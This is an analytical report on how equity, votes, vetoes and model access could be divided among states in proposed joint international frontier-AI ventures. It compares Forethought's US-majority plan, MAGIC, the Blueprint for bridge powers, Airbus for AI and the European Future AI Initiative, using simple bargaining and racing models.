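# Shares and Votes for States in a Joint International AI Project

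## What a state's share in a joint AI venture would carry

A joint AI venture is an organisation or company that several states own together, directly or through bodies they nominate, and that builds frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Researchers who propose one usually base it on an older institution, such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a global satellite network. The designs differ on whether the United States, or any state, should hold a majority, and on whether states would do better to buy into a private company.

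Most of these proposals contain some form of the same bargain: a state that could train frontier models itself, or that supplies the chips, machines or people others need to train them, accepts limits on what it builds or sells in return for a share of the venture. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, sets out one detailed version. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Under its plan, a state outside the venture that stops training frontier models counts as a state in good standing. That state gets cheap but restricted use of the venture's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. A state that keeps training frontier models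 gets none of this, and members exclude it from AI-related trade.

### The rights in the bundle

"Equity" covers several rights that a charter can grant separately. The most familiar is the dividend, a share of the profits. Another is the right to vote. A member's voting weight is the percentage of all votes it casts, which may differ from the percentage of the venture it owns. A board seat lets a member see plans and papers early and speak before the vote.

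A charter can create a veto in two ways. It can require a named state's consent for certain decisions, or it can require a supermajority, meaning a set share of the votes above one half. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, any member or group with more than one third can block it; if it needs 85%, just over 15% is enough. Such a member or group is called a blocking minority.

Access to models comes in degrees. A state may send queries to a model on the venture's computers through an interface (an API) that the venture can close, or it may hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A state that holds the weights can run that model without anyone's permission, but it still depends on the venture for the next one. Rights to know-how (training methods, data, places for its engineers) matter more to a state that wants to keep the option of building alone. Exit rights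 determine whether a departing state takes money, a licence, a copy of the weights or nothing.

Company law lets a corporation separate these rights by issuing several classes of share. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketches a company with three classes that all share in profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. As an invented example, suppose the company issues 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, with equal profit per share. Holders of the third class then collect 1% of the profit and cast 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, about 85%. Bostrom suggests that anyone in the world might buy the first class, while only citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two, which would make the extra votes a reward for accepting the framework. In Forethought's proposed venture, companies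 may buy equity but get no votes, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board.

Access deserves its own clause in any charter, because owning shares does not guarantee it. In an answer that parliament received on 31 August, Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through a domestic American decision in which Europe had no say. Aerdts added that the loss applied to all users. A Dutch pension fund with Anthropic shares would have kept its claim on the profits, but its members would still have lost access to the models.

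A state can have power over the venture that its percentage of shares or votes does not reflect. A founding member, meaning a state that negotiates the charter, can write in rights for itself that later members lack. A host state, meaning one where the venture has staff, data centres or its legal seat, can legislate, carry out inspections and, as a last resort, seize assets, whatever its voting weight.

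### Granted and purchased shares

A state can come by its share in two ways. It receives a granted share for its restraint or consent, without payment. It pays for a purchased share, either in money or through an in-kind contribution of parts, chips, staff or services. Forethought's scheme contains both. Founding members invest in proportion to their equity and later members buy in, while 10% of the equity is set aside, free of charge, for all countries in good standing. (The allocation key, the rule that turns facts such as population or GDP into percentages, is a separate matter.)

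Only the granted share is compensation in the strict sense. A state that pays $8 billion for a holding worth $8 billion has exchanged one asset for another and received nothing for the programme it gave up. A purchase can still include some compensation if the right to buy is itself scarce and valuable, or if the seller offers a discount. A state that pays $5 billion for the same holding has in effect bought five eighths of it and received the rest as a grant. In-kind contributions can be just as hard to classify. A country that delivers chipmaking machines to the venture is paying for its share, whereas one that promises to sell such machines to nobody else is giving something up, and a single contract could easily contain both promises.

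### When a state would accept

A government that weighs the offer will compare it with what it could expect alone. In symbols, it accepts if

*sV* + *A* − *P* ≥ *pG* − *C* − *R*

On the left, *s* is the state's share of the profits, *V* the venture's expected profit (allowing for the chance that it fails), *A* the value of access to the models, and *P* the price the state pays, which is zero if the share is granted. On the right, *p* is the state's chance of succeeding alone, *G* the gain if it succeeds, *C* the cost of the programme, and *R* the expected damage from accidents, theft and retaliation.

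This example uses invented figures, in billions of dollars. A mid-sized power that goes alone has a one-in-five chance of gaining 300, which gives an expected gain of 60. The programme costs 40 and the expected damage is 10, so going alone is worth 10. The joint venture has an expected profit of 400 and offers the state 2% of it, worth 8, and access worth 5. The last column below adds a penalty of the kind Forethought proposes. A state that refuses to join loses 6 in AI-related trade, which reduces the value of going alone to 4.

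| Offer | Worth to the state | Accepts when going alone is worth 10? | Accepts when going alone is worth 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% granted, with access | 8 + 5 = 13 | yes | yes |
| 2% granted, without access | 8 | no | yes |
| 2% purchased at full value, with access | 8 − 8 + 5 = 5 | no | yes |

The bottom row shows that a state can accept its share without being fully compensated. Under threat of exclusion, the state signs even though it ends up worse off by 5 than if nobody had founded the venture. Many signatures on a treaty would therefore be poor evidence that its shares were fair.

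The calculation differs for other states. A state with a 2% chance of success would spend 40 to gain an expected 6, so it would never start its own project and would accept almost any grant to join. But it would give up almost nothing by joining, so the venture would gain little restraint for its money. A supplier's alternative is to keep exporting rather than build its own models. If joining means forgoing 12 in exports, the offer of 13 barely covers the loss. Suppliers can also bargain by threatening to withhold goods. Forethought lists the threat to deny the United States graphics chips or lithography machines among the "sticks" that might bring it into a joint project.

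A fixed percentage also becomes less attractive to a capable state as expectations for AI rise. If every gain in the example were ten times larger and the costs stayed the same, the offer would be worth 80 + 50 = 130 and going alone would be worth 600 − 50 = 550. For the offer to match that, the state would need 12.5% of the venture instead of 2%. The expected damage would probably rise too, which would narrow the gap, but governments that come to believe in very large returns will ask for larger shares, possibly after the charter has fixed the percentages.

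It is unclear how far the choice to join can be measured in money. Forethought argues that other countries would join because outsiders would have little control over AGI and, at worst, would risk "total disempowerment". A government that takes this seriously will care much less about dividends than about the veto, the weights and the sovereignty pledge, and whether anyone could enforce them.

### How a stake in a rival's success bears on safety

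Besides serving as payment, a share may change how a state behaves if it keeps building AI. That argument usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short game theory paper later published in *AI and Society* (2016).

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). This *s* is unrelated to the share *s* above. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

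Consider the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, because the enmity only matters if the AI works. So the cut brings in ε*se*/μ. It also costs ε/*n*, the extra risk of disaster times the one-in-*n* chance that this team would have won anyway. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own choice alone, when the two amounts are equal:

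*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*.

Enmity is in the denominator, so less of it means more safety. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and full enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving enmity lowers that chance to 50%, and halving it again leads the teams to take every precaution. The effect is weaker when teams know more. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk only from 83% to 78% if each team knows its own capability, and from 83% to 67% if each knows every team's capability. This is a drawback for a joint venture, because owners who share a board will learn a good deal about each other's progress.

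Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology or a merger into joint projects, and a merger would also reduce *n*. They do not discuss shareholdings, but these could lower enmity too, because a state that profits from a rival's success has less reason to dread it. Bostrom makes this point in his later paper, writing that investment by rivals may "on the margin" reduce their willingness to race.

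The caution seems right, because the size of the stake matters a great deal. Suppose two fully hostile rivals each promise the other a fraction *t* of the value of their own success. Winning is then worth 1 − *t* and losing to a successful rival is worth *t*, so enmity on the model's scale drops from 1 to (1 − 2*t*)/(1 − *t*). To halve enmity, each must promise the other a third. In the no-information case, exchanging 2% lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to about 74.5%. Granting a state a share of a few percent might persuade it to stop, but on these numbers it would hardly make a state that continued any more careful.

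The model makes heavy simplifications, several of which Armstrong and colleagues list. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, capabilities are independent, and the teams go straight to equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. The model caps enmity at 1, which leaves out a government that would rather see a disaster than its rival's victory. Safety and speed trade off one for one, there is a single winner, and no team can inspect, sanction or steal from another. A dividend also affects only one part of enmity. If a state dreads a rival's success because it expects coercion afterwards, the money may not lower *e* much.

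### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

In March 2026 Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) described the United States and China as dominant in frontier models, computing power and applications, and in September Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judged that no single middle power could match either. Companies build the frontier models. When Bostrom wrote in 2025, no international body ran a frontier project, and no national government was publicly known to run one. By June 2026 American officials were considering a public stake in AI, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026), but national ownership would give other states nothing.

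The main joint initiative of the autumn concerned oversight. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a non-binding call for mandatory testing before release and for a possible new institution under the United Nations (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. A body that sets and verifies standards has no profits to divide, so the question of shares does not come up.

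On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. It says the states also plan to add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes a plan in which the states will form a consortium to be the lab's shareholder, and work will start in the second quarter of 2027.

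EFAI is thus a jointly owned AI venture, or soon will be, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it will research frontier models. But no government appears to have proposed that a state give up its own AI venture in exchange for a share in a common one. The Élysée text presents the lab as an addition to Europe's existing AI companies, which governments are to go on supporting. As a non-profit, EFAI will pay no dividends. Libnanews found no rule in the launch document for dividing the computing hours among the states or for licensing the results, and these are most of what a share in such a lab could carry. The budget is also modest. Forethought, extrapolating from the growth in computing power, expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, roughly a thousand times EFAI's initial budget.

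## The case for a venture with a United States majority

EFAI has only European governments behind it. Forethought's plan, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a joint venture needs the United States and that the United States will insist on controlling it. William MacAskill, a philosopher and senior research fellow at the institute, published the plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", in January 2026 as a tentative best guess. He expects many of the details to be wrong and has no current plans to take the work further, but he gives exact percentages and a draft treaty in plain English so that others have something definite to criticise.

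### Who would own it

The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founding members would hold 15% between them, an average of just under 2% each. Four of these (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The remaining four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. States in good standing would share 10%. The venture would sell the other 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs.

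| Class | Equity | Votes | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52%, purchased | yes | half of the venture's computing capacity on its soil; right to buy frontier chips |
| Eight other founders | 15% together, purchased | yes | the other half of the capacity; right to buy frontier chips |
| States that join later | purchased from the 23% | yes | right to buy frontier chips |
| Companies and individuals | purchased from the same 23% | no | none beyond profit |
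| Non-members in good standing | 10% together, granted | apparently none | restricted use of models; AI trade; sovereignty pledge |
| Other non-members | none | no | none; members shut them out of AI trade |

MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which implies that the granted shares carry no votes. If so, the United States would hold more than 52% of the votes.

Forethought's choice of founders rests on trust and leverage. The Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the chip suppliers have what MacAskill calls hard power over AI development. He leaves China out because he presumes the United States would refuse it as a founder, though he would encourage it to join later. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop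 AGI*, he suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get its equity at a reduced rate in exchange for providing chip factories, which would make its share partly a grant.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for stopping development instead of sharing it, treats China differently. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its executive council, and neither could take a proactive decision without the other.

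The allocation looks odd if it is meant to compensate states for restraint. None of the eight allies receives its seat for giving up a frontier programme. China has such a programme, and it may either buy into a 23% pool shared with all other late buyers, including companies, or stop training and take its part of the 10%. On the reasoning set out earlier, a government that thinks it has a fair chance of building AGI alone would want far more than that.

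### What members pay and what they give up

The draft treaty lets members pay for their shares partly in goods and services. If every buyer paid the same price and the 10% for states in good standing came free, the United States would supply 52 of every 90 dollars, or about 58%, and receive 52% of the profit. For a training run costing $1 trillion, the United States would contribute roughly $578 billion and the eight allies an average of $21 billion each. The American share of the cost would be larger at first, because the venture would not yet have sold the 23%.

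Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member may still train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (individual calculations) if the venture approves and can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The venture could move the threshold as algorithms improve. A non-member keeps its good standing if it has verifiably not tried to pass the threshold without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. Besides the benefits in the table, it is promised a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", a phrase that MacAskill does not define. He also does not say whether a state would lose its good standing because of a private company's training run, which a real charter would have to settle.

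### The interim charter

The treaty sets up an interim arrangement, so none of the percentages would be permanent. The members must agree definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

MacAskill takes the idea from Intelsat, where American negotiators got early control in exchange for promising to renegotiate. He and Rose Hadshar describe that bargain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Both sides thought the American lead in satellites would shrink, so the Europeans could expect more bargaining power later. The Americans cared most about the early technical choices. Interim terms also sped up the agreement, because the negotiators could postpone their disagreements.

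Another reason, from MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), is that lasting institutions for a world with AGI are very hard to design. They expect people to design them better after more thought and with help from the AI itself. Until then, they would keep each country's voting weight fixed. If votes followed population, a country could take control by multiplying its citizens, who might be digital after AGI. If every country had an equal vote, around 100 small states would each have at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States.

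The allies would take a considerable risk on the renegotiation. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any new terms that needed two thirds, and the draft contains no rule for what happens if the talks fail. The satellite bargain worked because everyone expected American dominance to fade. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that if it grows instead, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A deadline five years after AGI is also little comfort if the venture has become the most powerful body in the world by then, which they think is possible.

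### Why the United States would join

The 52% figure is mainly an estimate of what the United States would agree to. MacAskill assumes that such a venture cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. He also regards American domination, through companies or a government programme, as the most likely alternative. The Intelsat precedent leaves it unclear how firm the American limit is, since the United States began there with about 60% of the votes and accepted a cap of 40% nine years later.

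According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits of an international project are available if other countries have meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States "calls the shots" day to day. The United States would therefore give up little control. MacAskill writes that, in return, other countries would share the cost, and researchers abroad who might hesitate to help build an AGI under sole American control would be more willing to work on it. Some of the best American researchers, who could be reluctant to join a government project and accept its security rules, might also be more willing. The partners could also give the venture priority access to advanced chips, or promise to sell the most advanced ones only to it.

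A similar proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), includes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Because buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, the partnership would commit in advance to buying the next one. MacAskill likewise suggests that governments promise to buy very large numbers of chips at a future date, which would reduce uncertainty for manufacturers.

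MacAskill also lists threats that the allies could make. Besides withholding chips and chipmaking machines, they could sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI products. They could start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its model weights to China. Some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. MacAskill admits that many of these steps seem unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near. He also thinks the threats would not need to be very credible, because the venture would require so little of the United States.

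The last point is the weak one, I think many American officials would say — and with reason.

The plan would place half of the venture's computing capacity abroad and require foreign consent before a model could be deployed. These are large concessions for a government that expects to win on its own. The allies' leverage is also uneven and may not last. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, is a founder, but Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is not. Forethought's Intelsat paper notes that American dependence on both could end once the United States builds its own industry or owns enough chips to develop AGI, so the allies would do best to bargain early.

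The case for a joint venture depends heavily on what American leaders believe about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. If they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is a relatively important reason for a joint venture. If they take an explosion seriously, they will accept much larger costs, and the more extreme threats become more plausible. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet, but that a joint venture is more likely if they take an explosion seriously.

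### What the allies would gain

For the allies, the alternative to a joint project is an AGI that the United States builds alone. According to Forethought's Intelsat paper, their main gains from joining would be better access to the technology and influence over its governance. The paper also argues that the size of the potential gains would help negotiations, because even a small fraction could be worth an enormous amount. This is plausible for a country such as New Zealand, which could not realistically run its own programme. MacAskill proposes that a few democracies first form a bloc to strengthen their bargaining position, then make a deal with the United States, and only then invite all other countries.

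He and Hadshar also make a political argument for several owners. Whoever runs the first AGI project decides what its AI will obey. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a large enough lead, it could automate most of the economy, disarm other powers and become a de facto world government. It would then matter enormously whether one leader could capture the project.

MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a deliberately simple model in which the leader of any democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, and their ambitions are independent, the risk is 0.2ⁿ. This is 20% with one leader and 0.16% with four.

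### How far a majority owner is checked

The model's result is less reassuring for a venture in which one state holds 52%. That state can decide matters that need a simple majority alone, so *n* is one and the risk is still 20%. The protection comes from the higher threshold for major decisions, which include the choice of company to build the AI, the limits on whom the AI may serve, deployment, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty. In Forethought's summary, these need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would therefore have to consent, and the risk in the model would fall below 0.01%. The draft treaty requires only the two thirds of votes, so the strength of the check depends on which version the members adopt.

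It is also generous to assume that members would turn authoritarian independently of one another. If there were a 3% chance of a common shock that turned all the members authoritarian, adding members could never bring the risk below 3%. In a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, Ebenezer Dukakis argues that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so once national elections affect control of the venture, the member states might come to behave like a single electorate with a single point of failure.

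MacAskill's best reply is that the members can instruct the AI not to help a leader seize power at home. Every other member has an interest in denying an American president this help, and the Americans have the same interest regarding their partners' leaders. This instruction could protect citizens even if the members disagreed about nearly everything else. But it has to be built into the AI before anyone attempts a coup, and the partners need to be able to confirm that it is there. He also proposes kill switches and divided weights, in case the United States tries to take the data centres for itself.

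### Representation, secrecy and concentration of power

MacAskill concedes that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way for other countries to have any meaningful influence. MacAskill and Hadshar add that moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31% in the countries most likely to take part. These arguments concern avoiding autocracy and preserving a range of moral views. They give a Brazilian or a Nigerian little reason to accept decisions by governments she cannot vote out. The granted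 equity and the sovereignty pledge matter more to her.

More members also mean more places from which someone could steal the weights. To prevent theft, Forethought's plan relies on very strong security and on sharing benefits with outsiders so that they have less reason to steal. The Five Eyes countries are used to sharing secrets with each other, but this helps only in part because four of the nine founders are outside that group. The earlier Intelsat paper describes two ways to avoid this problem: limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving full technical access to a small founding group and less to everyone else. The first would exclude the chip suppliers, whose leverage is a large part of the plan.

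*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also from Forethought, makes the most thorough case against a single project. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western development would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to stay in business. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and its staff could more easily make them secretly loyal to one person. Checks and balances might help, but the project's leaders could abandon them once they were powerful enough. Centralisation might also prompt China to speed up. The paper considers Western projects in general. In a joint venture, foreign shareholders might make the checks harder to abandon, but only if they could enforce them.

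Critics raised the same worry when the plan appeared. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in February, Wiblin told MacAskill that people on Twitter had called the plan dystopian because an American-led project that removes its competitors looks like an ideal setting for a power grab. MacAskill agreed there was "a huge tension" and called this the main worry about such a project. He answered that a joint venture would probably come about only if the alternative were a purely American government project, which he considers a good deal more dangerous.

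That answer is weaker if the alternative is a group of well-regulated private companies, and companies were still building the frontier models in late 2026. MacAskill is also less sure of the plan than when he first wrote it. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter edition, he says he now gives more weight to the possibility that the intelligence explosion will be relatively muted, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended.

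## The case for a venture in which no state holds a majority

MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52%, but other designs have no majority owner. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be a treaty body open to all states. It would end the race to build frontier models by being the only lawful developer of advanced AI. A second proposal, a partnership of states outside the United States and China, would let its members enter that race and compete with both countries.

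### A single lawful developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one institution be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the figure in Forethought's draft treaty. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Signatories would order cloud providers to block larger training runs and would check each other's enforcement. They would also refuse to sell AI chips, or the designs and machines for making them, to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

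The consortium would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. Its first products would be scientific results, for instance in medicine. It would build general-purpose systems, which might earn large profits, only later and only if it could control them.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project with a first group of supporting countries, provided that all other countries received an early, credible promise of admission. The project would be based in a neutral place such as Singapore. Many states could join the moratorium, but few would take part in the most advanced research, and staff would vet findings before sharing them even with researchers from signatory countries. A small member would therefore benefit from work it could not inspect.

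The paper says that signatories would share these benefits "equitably". It does not say whether that means equal amounts per country or per person, or something else, and it has no rule on ownership, votes or a board. It also sets aside political feasibility. The proposal does not exclude a majority for one state, although that would fit badly with a body that is supposed to be collective.

This vagueness does little harm for the early scientific results, because the consortium could give every member the formula for a drug at almost no extra cost. Profits are different, because a dollar paid to one member cannot go to another. If the members waited until the profits arrived to decide how to divide them, they would be bargaining over a monopoly already in operation, and those that had closed their own programmes years before would have little leverage. A capable state would be wise to insist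 on an allocation key before it signed.

MAGIC's payments would hardly compensate the leading states, even if "equitably" is read generously. Suppose a government expects to gain 150 from going alone, at a cost of 40, and would receive benefits worth 10 from the consortium. By the rule set out earlier, it joins only if it expects at least 100 of damage from going alone. The threat to withhold chips means little to the United States, whose companies design most of them. The United States and China would therefore have little reason to join MAGIC other than fear of disaster.

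### A partnership outside the two leading states

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses governments that worry more about being left behind. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning. They call the venture's intended members "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent, data and computing capacity, but too little to stay at the frontier alone.

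Abecassis and colleagues argue that states face risks whether they rely on foreign AI or limit their use of it. A state that relies on American or Chinese systems gives the supplier's government leverage over it. That government could copy sensitive data, degrade or cut off the service, or withhold the best models, and the supplier's values would shape every application built on its models. A state that limits its use of foreign AI may fall behind in productivity, science and military power. They consider importing closed models, adopting open ones (whose weights anyone can download) and backing a national company, and find each inadequate. They rate a multinational partnership best for competitiveness and sovereignty, at a shared and manageable cost. This comparison gives the partnership an advantage, because it is still a proposal, while the three alternatives exist and have visible faults.

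Scale is the obvious obstacle. According to the *Blueprint*, the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in October 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, or about 7% of the American total.

Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" to deliver more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, the total would be more than six times what those six countries had. But the European Union opened its call for the sites, now seven, only on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), so 2027 now looks very optimistic. The chips would also come largely from American companies, as the *Blueprint* acknowledges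 in its notes, so a venture founded to escape American control would need American export licences for years.

An equal partnership would be affordable on the *Blueprint*'s cost projections, but most conceivable coalitions could not afford it on Forethought's. The *Blueprint* projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Ten equal partners could pay for both in 2028 with $2.7 billion each, before salaries, failed experiments and the next model. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and cite the head of Anthropic's expectation that single runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. If the *Blueprint*'s growth rate continued, the leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought expects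 $1 trillion at about that time.

The figure on talent also overstates the partnership's strength. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for California long ago. Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries, enough computing power and an ethical mission could "call home" many of them. That is possible, but the partnership would still have to recruit the 87, and many would have to move.

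### What the partners would share

Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the *Blueprint* on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. States could train a model together and each run their own copy. This would suit governments that want to keep their data at home, and it would make the licence the most valuable part of a member's share.

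The *Blueprint* offers two ways to allocate licences. All members could receive the same rights, or members could contribute agreed amounts of money, computing time, data or staff and receive licences and access in proportion. The second option draws on CERN. The founders would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The proposal does not prescribe who would own the partnership or how its members would vote. It recommends only that decisions be rapid and that member states supervise the managers but leave them to run the work.

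Allocating access in proportion to contribution suits a trained model less well than a telescope. Telescope time is scarce, so an hour given to one user is unavailable to others, but licensing a model to a second member takes almost nothing from the first. Restricting a small member's licence would therefore waste value to discourage free riding. Founders could avoid this waste by giving every member the full model and basing each member's share of the profits, or its place in the queue for shared computing time, on its contribution.

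Members would hold what this report calls purchased shares. The *Blueprint* does not ask anyone to stop national work and gives no credit for doing so. A government that moves its supercomputer and best engineers to the partnership would also weaken its own programme, but it would receive shares only for the contribution.

MAGIC and the partnership would also have opposite effects on safety in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. MAGIC would leave a single lawful developer, with no rival to outrun and so no reason to cut precautions. A partnership that competes with the United States and China would raise the number of teams from two to three. With full enmity, μ = 0.5 and no information about capability, this raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 83%. The model assumes that all teams draw their capabilities from the same range, so it overstates the pressure a weak newcomer would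 create. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to improve safety, because scarce researchers would prefer a responsible employer and other laboratories would have to improve to keep them. That could happen, but only if the venture is good enough to attract researchers away from the leading laboratories.

### An Airbus for AI and a European laboratory

A few months before the *Blueprint*, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more commercial arrangement. Each country would nominate a private company, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory, such as Japan's RIKEN. These organisations would join in a "Public AI Company" to train base models and sell them under one brand. Each organisation would then own and run its own adapted version, much as national airlines own and fly the aircraft they buy from Airbus.

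Tan and colleagues say that states could take equity stakes in the venture. It could be a merger, a cooperative or a federation, though they think a custom structure is most likely. They reject permanent national quotas for contributions because quotas might lead governments to protect their own companies at the venture's expense. Which organisation a state nominates would matter as much as the percentage it holds. If France nominated Mistral, some of the French share could belong to private investors, possibly foreign ones. Tan and colleagues cite Silo, a Finnish AI company that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD acquired it.

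They would start with two laboratories, ten people and about $150,000 of computing time, enough for a trial product in three months. They are cautious because the product might not win customers. By their figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's rival product had less than 4% in France. Without customers, equity in the company would pay nothing, although the models might still be useful to governments.

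The European Future AI Initiative has a clearer owner, the planned consortium of states. Libnanews reports that other states may join the consortium, and that the laboratory itself will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The private partners, including AMD, have promised €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help. If the consortium is the only shareholder, as Libnanews suggests, the partners providing most of the announced budget will own none of the laboratory.

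| Design | Who would own it | What members would receive |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | not specified | benefits shared "equitably"; limited access to research |
| *Blueprint* | not specified | licences and access, perhaps in proportion to contribution |
| *Airbus for AI* | left open; states could take equity | their own versions of jointly trained models |
| European Future AI Initiative | a consortium of states | licences and division of computing hours not yet settled |

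The laboratory's research plans also differ from those of the leading American companies. It intends to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation, which the Élysée describes as too long-term for private venture capital alone. This would be a sensible use of a small budget if present methods stall. If those methods keep working, the laboratory will probably produce good science but leave its owners as dependent on foreign models as before.

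### The price of reaching the frontier

In *The Moonshot*, written after Washington cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argues that a state which truly needs sovereign AI must compete using methods already known to work. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". In an interview with Tom Reed, summarised in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Waiting a year would therefore add about $200 billion, more than the $125 billion a coalition would have spent in that year had it started.

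Brookings expects five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make more than $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, which is more than Leicht's whole four-year budget, although only part of it is for AI. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match this spending and recommends that they concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than price.

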